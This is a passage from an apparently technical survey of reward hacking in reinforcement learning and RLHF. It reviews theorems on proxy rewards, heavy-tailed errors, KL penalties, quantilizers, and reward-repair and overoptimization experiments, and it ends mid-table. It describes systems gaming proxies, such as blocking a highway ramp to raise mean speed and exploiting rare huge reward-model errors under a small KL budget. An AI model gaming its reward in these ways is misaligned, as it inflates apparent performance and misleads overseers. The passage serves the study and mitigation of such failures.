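The second row adds a reward for the bedroom, and this patch works even though the proxy still gives no reward for the kitchen. However, it works only if the robot cannot choose its actions at random. A robot that can might clean the attic with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise do nothing, which is worth 0.6 under both the true reward and the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher.

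Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. The argument is short when the system can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose another policy π is worth as much as a 30 percent chance of the best policy under the true reward, and as much as a 70 percent chance under the proxy. A 50 percent chance of the best policy is then better than π under the true reward but worse under the proxy. The two rewards avoid this conflict only if the percentages match for every π, in which case both rank all policies in the same order.

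The full theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. It therefore still applies when we consider only policies that come close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

This is the closest that theory comes to the claim that no series of patches can succeed. Each added term yields another proxy, and every proxy is hackable until it ranks policies exactly right. But the definition is very strict. Misranking one pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the two differ only slightly and no search would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. The proxy would wrongly rank this below washing dishes, but there is no need to worry that training will produce such a policy. They also stress that a hackable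 reward is far from certain to be hacked.

The result is different if the system can choose from only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every reward then has an unhackable partner that isn't trivial and doesn't copy its ranking, provided that at least two policies on the list differ in how often they take each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. Each policy's frequencies define a point in space, and these points must not all lie on one line. Two policies aren't enough because a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or call them equal, and none of these gives a partner of the required kind. The 2026 paper also extends the theory to imperfect models of the world, where it finds a similar impossibility but no guarantee for finite lists.

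Designers may not need a guarantee about every pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies how to correct a proxy from feedback and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to only two policies, the one that scores highest on the repaired reward and the reference policy. If the first scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired reward, it scores at least as high on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover any other policy, including those that training passes through, but it means that a repaired reward can rule out ending up worse than the reference policy even if it ranks other policies incorrectly.

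### When a second measure helps

Whether a faulty proxy is worth optimising also depends on how big its errors are and how often big ones occur. The definition of hackability ignores both. In the earlier bell-curve model, where the true value and the error are independent and equally spread out, an option that scores t has an expected true value of t/2.

Suppose the designers find a second proxy for the same goal, with an error of the same size, and average the two. If the errors are unrelated, averaging halves the error variance, and the expected true value rises from t/2 to t/(1 + 1/2) = 2t/3. If the second proxy makes exactly the same errors as the first, the average equals the first proxy, and the expected value stays at t/2. The table shows some cases in between. Because a high average is harder to reach than a high single score, the last column gives the expected true value of the top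 scorer among a million random options.

| Proxy | Expected true value at a score of 10 | Expected true value of the top scorer in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Two, same errors | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Two, unrelated errors | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Ten, errors correlated at 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Ten, unrelated errors | 9.1 | 4.6 |

Choosing by true value would give about 4.9. Having measures with unrelated errors matters more than having many measures. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, even an unlimited number of measures does no better than two with unrelated errors. This partly answers Manheim and Garrabrant's footnote, which suggested that several metrics behave much like one. That is true of metrics that share their errors, such as ten reward models that learned from the same raters. The models will share any biases the raters have,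 and averaging can't remove those biases.

Errors can also depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied this for bell curves. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high where the goal is low. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected true value is roughly

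m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives m/2, and with b = 1/2 it gives 2m/3, as above. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result only for errors that vary less than the goal does. This restriction matters because with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same expression gives −m/4, so a higher score indicates a worse option even though the distributions are bell curves. Raters who like flattery could produce such an error if flattering answers tend to be worse and flattery affects ratings more than quality does.

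### When large errors are common

An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A *light* tail falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, as a bell curve's does. Financial losses often have heavy tails, so a single day can bring a bigger loss than a bell-curve model would predict in centuries. When the error has a heavy tail, an option's extreme score is most likely due to one enormous error.

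In a numerical comparison, the true value still follows a bell curve with an average of 0, and the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is roughly bell-shaped in the middle but has heavy tails.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
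| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

With heavy tails, the best score to aim for is about 3. Beyond that, the expected true value falls back towards the average, which is what the designers would expect from picking an option at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does.

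Averaging doesn't prevent it. If one of two proxies has an error of 200, their average still has an error of about 100. At an average score of 100, the expected true value is again about 0.04. Using the lower of the two scores is better, because both errors must then be large at once to inflate it. But the lower of two such errors still has a heavy tail, so the expected true value eventually falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the design of better ways to combine metrics to future work.

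*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* estimates how selective designers can safely be when they choose options by a proxy. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 over all options and the errors are thick-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors, the paper's rough criterion for keeping a useful correlation among the selected options allows much stricter selection, down to about one option in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. Designers can therefore tell little from a correlation measured on ordinary cases about how hard they can optimise a proxy, unless they also know the shape of its errors.

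That paper called Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a *benign* form, in which the correlation between the proxy and the true value tends to zero among the top options, but the true value keeps rising. The bell curves in the first table of averages are an example. Designers who watched only the correlation would conclude that their proxy had stopped working and might stop optimising too soon.

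They also give an example of the strong form in which the errors depend on the goal. True values are positive and average 1, and worse options tend to have larger errors. Above a score of 100, the expected true value is about 0.01 for one heavy-tailed error and about 0.0001 for another whose tail is lighter but still heavy. The lighter tail does more harm because an extreme error then requires an even worse option. This complicates the rule that heavier tails are worse, which earlier work had derived for independent errors.

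### What a KL penalty can guarantee

How much a KL penalty achieves also depends on the tails of the errors. If the reference policy produces answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained policy produces it with probability P(x), their KL divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

and training maximises the average proxy score minus β times this quantity. A large β holds the system close to the reference policy.

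With independent bell-curve errors, the penalty works well. If the reference policy's true values and errors both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best trained policy has an average true value of 1/β and an average score of 2/β, so half of the apparent gain is real, however small β gets. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result for light-tailed errors. If the error is independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, the trained policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

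When scores have heavy tails, the KL penalty can fail almost completely. Suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the new policy instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is still at least 10 and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the reference policy's scores followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

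At least 99 percent of the new policy's answers match what the reference policy would have given, and the rest owe their scores to huge errors. The true value therefore stays about the same as before training, while the score rises enormously. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though in their theorem "catastrophic" means only that the gain is worthless. They prove that such policies exist whenever the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, and that this applies to language models in RLHF. They don't claim that training will find them, since other policies can also earn very high rewards.

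Limiting the total divergence instead of penalising it may not help. Kwa and colleagues imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. Under a fixed limit, the system can exploit larger errors less often, which keeps its average score the same but uses less of the permitted divergence. When the score is already large, giving up quality lowers it less than giving up exploits. A bounded reward prevents this particular failure. If the designers cap every score at 10, exploiting a very large error 1 percent of the time adds at most about 0.1 to the average.

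To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, although Starling's distribution for random text was ambiguous. They also searched with an attack algorithm for inputs that Starling overrated. The best one scored only about 2 points more than the chat model's average. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 points, which is very little for a divergence of 13.35.

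This result is reassuring for those two models, but a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. The guarantee for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

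If the problem is too much optimisation, designers can keep the proxy and limit how far they optimise it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop optimising. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a many-dimensional space. A reward function is then a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a wall, then along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy reward.

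A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A policy is a point (x, y), the true reward is x, and the proxy is x + 2y. The allowed policies form the triangle bounded by the lines x + y = 3, x = −1 and y = −1, and training starts at (0, 0).

| Stage of training | Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the first wall | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
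| Slides to the corner | (−1, 4) | 7 | −1 |

If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the path reaches the first wall. The wall then turns the path away from the proxy's direction, perhaps towards something people dislike, so the true reward may fall.

Designers who know that the angle is at most θ can stop training before the true reward starts to fall. They measure how much the proxy gains per unit of distance moved and stop when this falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. Here the angle is about 63 degrees and the threshold is 2. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest along this path.

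The rule is deliberately pessimistic. If the true reward were −0.6x + 0.8y, which lies at the same angle on the other side of the proxy, it would be 1 at the wall and 3.8 at the corner. Designers who know only the angle can't tell the two cases apart, so the rule makes them stop at the wall even when continuing to the corner would increase the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and an unrelated random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments run without the rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most of the imperfect proxies caused no fall even without the rule, but the 19.3 percent isn't an estimate for proxies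 that people design, whose errors are hardly random.

The guarantee also requires a correct θ. If the true angle is larger than the designers think, the result can be as bad as with no rule. They can estimate the angle if they have some expensive way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement. Knowing θ would also let them use an added term instead of the rule. Karwowski and colleagues derive a penalty on the part of a policy's position that is perpendicular to the proxy's direction. Maximising the proxy minus this penalty gives the policy with the best worst-case result across all true rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. The added term is useful even though the proxy is still wrong, because the designers know how wrong it could be.

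### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed *quantilizers*, which limit optimisation without requiring an estimate of the proxy's error. A quantilizer starts from a reference policy, ranks that policy's possible actions by proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward.

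Suppose a cleaning robot has learned to vacuum as people do. In one hour out of every 1,000, a person knocks over a flowerpot and vacuums up the soil, and that hour scores highest. A maximiser would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent picks at random from the best 100 hours, so it knocks over the pot with a probability of 1 percent. In general, a quantilizer makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes an expected harm of h, a quantilizer causes at most h/q, whatever is wrong with the proxy and even if the designers don't know that flowerpots are a problem.

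The quantilizer with q = 10 percent can make no behaviour more than ten times as common, but a KL penalty sets no such limit. In the example with heavy tails, answers that had been one in a billion became one in a hundred, ten million times as common, at a divergence of only 0.15.

A quantilizer performs worse on average than an optimiser that always takes the top-scoring option. With one proxy and independent bell-curve errors, choosing at random from the top 10 percent of options gives an expected true value of 1.2, choosing from the top 1 percent gives 1.9, and taking the top scorer in a million gives 3.4. A quantilizer also can't do anything that the reference policy would never do, so it is of little use for tasks that nobody knows how to perform. Small risks also add up over repeated choices. A robot that makes a fresh choice every hour, with a 1 percent chance of choosing the flowerpot,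 has a 63 percent chance of knocking it over at least once in 100 hours. If its designers lower q to 0.1 percent to get better results, the top fraction contains only the hour with the flowerpot.

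## Experiments that repair hand-written reward functions

Theorems about flawed rewards don't establish how often ordinary training finds the flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in simulators, where they could write down a true reward and withhold it from the system. They trained systems on nine faulty proxies across four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong concept, such as how fast cars move instead of how long journeys take. The rest covered only part of the area or period that mattered.

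Pan and colleagues then varied how capable the systems were, using bigger neural networks, longer training, finer control over actions and less noisy observations. The more capable systems often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

The traffic task shows why. Some of the cars are autonomous and the others follow a model of human driving. People want short journeys, but the proxy is the mean speed of all vehicles. As an invented example, suppose nine cars are on a highway and one autonomous car is about to join from a ramp. If it merges, all ten cars drive at 25 metres per second and take 60 seconds to travel 1,500 metres. If it stops on the ramp for a whole five-minute run, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds. The mean speed rises from 25 to 27 metres per second, but the mean journey time also rises, from 60 seconds to 75. The mean journey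 time keeps rising for as long as the car waits, whereas one stopped car can lower the mean speed by only a limited amount.

Smaller networks let the car merge but larger ones blocked the ramp, and the true reward dropped abruptly where the behaviour changed. Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard that a badly designed machine would seem to work while it was weak, and that happened in this small simulator. A designer who tested the mean-speed reward only on small networks would have seen no decline to extrapolate from. Pan and colleagues proposed ways to detect such systems but didn't try to repair the rewards.

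### Learning the missing term

Designers can't write down the term that would turn a proxy into the true objective. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to learn it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the faulty reward and adds a correction g, a neural network that assigns a number to each step the system takes. It works in rounds:

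1. Train a system on the faulty reward plus the current g, which starts at zero.
2. Record some runs of this system and some runs of a reference policy.
3. Pair the runs and ask which of each pair is better.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons so far, and go back to step 1.

The comparisons alone don't determine g. Suppose the cleaning robot dumps dirt and vacuums it up again, the reference policy just vacuums, and people prefer the run with just vacuuming. To agree with them, g could lower the reward for dumping or raise the reward for vacuuming. PBRR chooses between such options by minimising a loss with three parts. The first grows when the corrected reward fails to predict people's choices. The second grows when g changes the reward of runs that the faulty reward had already ranked correctly. The third grows when g changes the reward of the better run in a pair that the faulty reward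 ranked wrongly. Together they favour corrections that lower the reward of the worse run in misranked pairs and leave other rewards unchanged. The influence of the last two parts fades as the comparisons accumulate, in case the faulty reward has errors of another kind.

This assumes that people who write reward functions by hand usually err by rewarding something too much. If so, g consists mostly of penalties for particular bad behaviour, and PBRR automates the writing of patches.

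When the guess is right, the method can repair the reward with a single comparison, as the paper's simplest case shows. A system chooses once among n actions. The faulty reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second, and the reference policy takes an action that is better than the bad one. Comparing the bad action with the reference policy's action lowers the bad action's reward, which leaves the best action ranked first. If the designers compared random pairs of actions instead, they would need n/2 comparisons on average before they tested the bad one, or 50 comparisons for 100 actions. In a companion case, the method gets stuck. Once the system's choice beats the reference policy's and the corrected reward ranks them the same way, new comparisons no longer reveal an error, even if some untried action is better.

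### Four tasks and a simulated rater

Three of the test tasks came from Pan and colleagues. The fourth is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Task | Fault in the reward | What a system trained on it does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Pays for mean speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a human driving model |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments' strategies |
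| Insulin | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Tomatoes | Also pays for standing at a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Learned to water only some of the tomatoes |

(In Pan and colleagues' version of the insulin task, health was the proxy and cost was the true reward. Later papers swapped them, so results on this task don't carry over from one to the other.)

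A program compared the runs in place of people, using the true reward with random errors that were more likely when two runs were nearly equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each method from three random starting points (seeds) and rescaled the results so that the reference policy scores 0 and a system trained on the true reward scores 1.

PBRR ended above 0 in all four tasks. After two rounds, it was well ahead of every alternative in three tasks, and in traffic it was level with a method that learned a whole reward from comparisons. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, about 3,000 in the insulin task and about 12,500 in the pandemic task. This is less feedback than it sounds like, because pairing 19 runs of one policy with 19 of another yields 361 comparisons.

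Keeping the system close to the reference policy, with the faulty reward unchanged, did worse than PBRR, even though the experimenters used the true reward to choose the best form and strength of this restriction. Unlike PBRR, however, this method had no comparisons to learn from, so the two weren't tested on equal terms.

Learning a reward from scratch sometimes matched PBRR, but its results fluctuated as comparisons were added. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned reward correctly reflected that better runs visited more tomatoes, but it gave credit for every moment spent at one, so the system stayed beside a single plant. Designers who can't see the true reward wouldn't know which round to stop at. Restricting the system to stay near the reference policy didn't bring this method up to PBRR's level.

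Residual reward modelling, which another group had used successfully on robots, failed in the most instructive way. It also adds a learned correction to the faulty reward, but it compares runs of the current system with each other and uses an ordinary loss. In the tomato task, every early run headed for the sprinkler. The simulated rater preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for the squares on that route. The next system took the same route, and the method learned more and more about one corner of the grid. Comparing the runs couldn't expose the fault because they all shared it.

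Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the two ingredients of PBRR separately. When they replaced its three-part loss with an ordinary one, PBRR became less stable and scored lower in every task. In the tomato grid, this version raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visited, and the system then neglected the others. Residual reward modelling with the three-part loss was as efficient as PBRR only in the traffic task.

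Three seeds are few for results this variable, so the researchers added six more for the main comparisons, mostly over fewer rounds. PBRR was significantly better than each of the other learning methods at some point in every task except traffic. Once comparisons had begun, none of those methods was significantly better than PBRR at any point.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that patches never work. Each round of PBRR resembles a round of the heroin story, but here a few rounds were enough. This is partly because g is a network that can extend a penalty to similar steps, and perhaps also because these simulators have few exploits.

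PBRR's performance also depended on the starting reward. It still worked when the initial reward function gave too little reward for good behaviour, although it then needed more comparisons in the tomato task. In the same task, it failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started with a randomly generated reward, although a random reference policy made little difference. The flawed objective therefore supplied useful information, which is a reason to patch it rather than discard it when it is roughly right.

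### Training for longer on the repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the repairs would last by training new systems on the finished rewards for longer than they had trained during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the true reward stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, the new systems did nearly as well as possible at first and then got worse as training continued.

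The middle version of the claim predicts this pattern, in which a patched proxy holds at one level of optimisation pressure and fails at a higher one. It happened in one of three tasks, which is too few to estimate a rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new system for about as long as the systems used in the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how the repaired reward can be used, and a designer who ignores the limit may get no warning. More comparisons after the longer training might have repaired the insulin reward again. Repeating the procedure at several training lengths would show whether the number of repairs levels off or keeps growing.

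### Restricting the system and keeping the reward

Other researchers leave the reward alone and add a term that limits how far the system may depart from a reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is much less demanding than requiring that the proxy never rank two policies in the wrong order.

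Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities that the two policies give to actions in each situation. In the insulin task, a system can give slightly less insulin at every step and stay close to the reference policy by that measure, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Their penalty instead compares *occupancy*, how often each policy is in each situation and takes each action there, which does detect the drift.

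They also replaced KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of P/Q − 1 under the new policy, where P and Q are the new and old frequencies. The policy described earlier, which exploited rare, huge errors, had a KL divergence of only 0.15 but has a χ² divergence of about 100,000, because χ² uses the ratio P/Q itself rather than its logarithm.

With these definitions they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

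where the gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under it. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 2. At a χ² divergence of 5, the true reward has gained at least 0.82. At 16 the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy wouldn't, since a correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour reveals nothing about other behaviour.

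The experiments used the same four kinds of task. The table shows their median results over five seeds, rescaled as before so that the reference policy scores 0 and a system trained on the true reward scores 1.

| Task | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −41 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Pandemic | −1.8 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Insulin | −18 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
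| Tomatoes | −1.3 | 0.18 | 1.24 |

The last score is above 1 because training on the true reward didn't find the best policy. In a fifth task, with a language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.8, and training with a χ² penalty gave 16.9. Occupancy makes no difference in this task because each answer is a single action.

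An added term can thus make a disastrous proxy useful without correcting any of its errors. The figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each at its best strength, and finding that strength required the true reward. Staying close to a mediocre reference policy also limits performance, as the pandemic row shows. The best variant they tried there, a KL penalty on the situations alone, reached only about 0.21.

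Sometimes no penalty strength makes the good policy score highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy scores 10 on the proxy, a good policy scores 14 and a reward-hacking one scores 30, and that the good policy is at a distance of 2 from the reference policy and the hacking one at 4. The good policy beats the reference policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, and beats the hacking policy only if it is above 8. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 20, any penalty between about 0.9 and 2 would work. The method therefore works only if bad behaviour is much further from the reference policy than good behaviour is. That holds in traffic, where human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

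*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether occupancy penalties like those of Laidlaw and colleagues could rank a good policy above two other trained policies in each of four gridworlds, using ten seeds. In many cases, no penalty strength did. The problem is in the objective itself, so a better training algorithm wouldn't solve it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, kept the assumption about correlation but used it differently. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They work out that worst case exactly, which gives the guarantee

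true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example above, the lower bound on the gain rises from 0.82 to 1.0 at a divergence of 5, but only from −0.5 to −0.48 at a divergence of 16. The bound improves most when a policy has diverged from the reference policy no further than its gain in proxy reward required.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in all their environments, and higher and steadier average results over a wide range of correlations. Their method optimises the worst case, so the averages are the more interesting finding. Designers still have to supply r. If they set it too high, the true reward may lie outside the set that the method protects against. If they set it very low, the system gains little by leaving the reference policy. A variant for rewards that are weighted sums of known features also shows which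 weights would do the most damage, which could help designers decide what to ask people about.

Another approach is to trust the reward less where it seems uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever value estimates or simulated annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking. This relies on the reward's errors being largest where there is disagreement. However, annotators could agree about the mean speed of traffic even though it is the wrong thing to maximise.

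### What the successful repairs had

Designers usually fix a hand-written reward by training a system, noticing something odd, editing the reward and training again, which is a little like PBRR. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this can work eventually but consider it slow and dependent on expertise. Designers making ad hoc patches usually stop after fixing the fault that prompted the patch. In PBRR, by contrast, people next judge runs from a system that optimises the patched reward, so they see the behaviour that the patch encourages. The traffic proxy looked good on ordinary driving, and the blocked ramp could appear only in runs of a system that had optimised the proxy.

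People have to judge optimised behaviour repeatedly, because each correction changes which behaviour scores best. The guarantee that PBRR does at least as well as the reference policy applies only at a round where the system's policy has stopped changing, and it assumes that the comparisons are free of error and cover every relevant pair of runs. People also have to keep control of the process, as in the theorems on updating a proxy while the world changes. This was easy in these experiments because no system carried over from one round to the next or could interfere with the correction. The experimenters reset each new system to the reference policy before training in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and started it from random settings in the tomato task.

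The true reward is the hardest part of these experiments to reproduce outside a simulator. It produced every comparison and every score. It also indirectly influenced the design of PBRR, because the experimenters chose the size and learning rate of the correction network partly from comparisons that included runs of a system trained on the true reward. In the tomato task, doubling the noise in the simulated rater's judgements made the results worse, and noise is a mild kind of error because it doesn't favour any particular behaviour. The simulated rater always knew which tomatoes were wet. A person who judged the garden by how it looked from the sprinkler would have preferred runs that ended at the sprinkler, and the correction would then have raised the reward for the fault it was meant to remove.

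## Experiments that correct learned reward models

Experimenters can write down the true reward in a simulator, but nobody can do that for a good answer to a question, and having people rate a language model's answers at every stage of training is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, replaces the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the *gold* model. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Each smaller model served as the proxy, and the gold model's score counted as the true objective.

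Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy with *best-of-n sampling* and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF experiments use. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. With both methods, the average gold score rose for a while and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing.

For example, they asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on a small proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of a hundred was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

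### Two curves and their peaks

The curves have simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original language model. With α and β as constants fitted to the data, the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The original model scores 0. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n (these values are invented). The gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = 2.5. The KL divergence at that point is d², or 6.25. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 6.25 at about 1,400 answers per question.

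| Answers per question | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling optimises only weakly against the reward model. Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and people are unlikely to sample enough answers to lose all of it.

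Reinforcement learning does not slow down in this way. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, reaches zero, at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5. The peak score is 0.90, at a KL divergence of 20. The score falls to 0.39 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at 148. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the formula gives a score of zero at e times the peak distance. A system that peaks after 1,000 steps would therefore return to its starting score after about 2,700.

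Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the results afterwards would have been. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward mostly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, because the optimised answers look less and less like those the proxy learned from. Simple noise would only slow the rise. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α. In the invented example, cutting β by a tenth would raise the peak from 0.90 to 1.07 and move it from a divergence of 20 to 35. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000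 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered less than in the simulators of Pan and colleagues, where more capable systems often did more harm. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

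### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence did not change. In the invented example, a system that a penalty holds at a divergence of 9 has a gold score of 0.84, and one held at 100 has a score of 0.39. An unpenalised system has the same scores when it passes those divergences, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which made the proxy overstate the gold score by more.

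A later paper on related training methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), cites this work for the statement that the KL term alone "has proven inadequate to prevent reward hacking". That is fair if "prevent" means correcting the reward model's errors. But stopping early can help a great deal. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty turned a large loss of true reward into a slight gain, though only after they had tuned its strength against the true reward. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings. It wouldn't carry over to a reward model with heavy-tailed errors, where a system can get huge scores that reflect no real improvement, even at a tiny KL divergence.

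### Several reward models instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If the models make different errors, comparing their scores can help catch those errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The table shows how each method would rank three invented answers.

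| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
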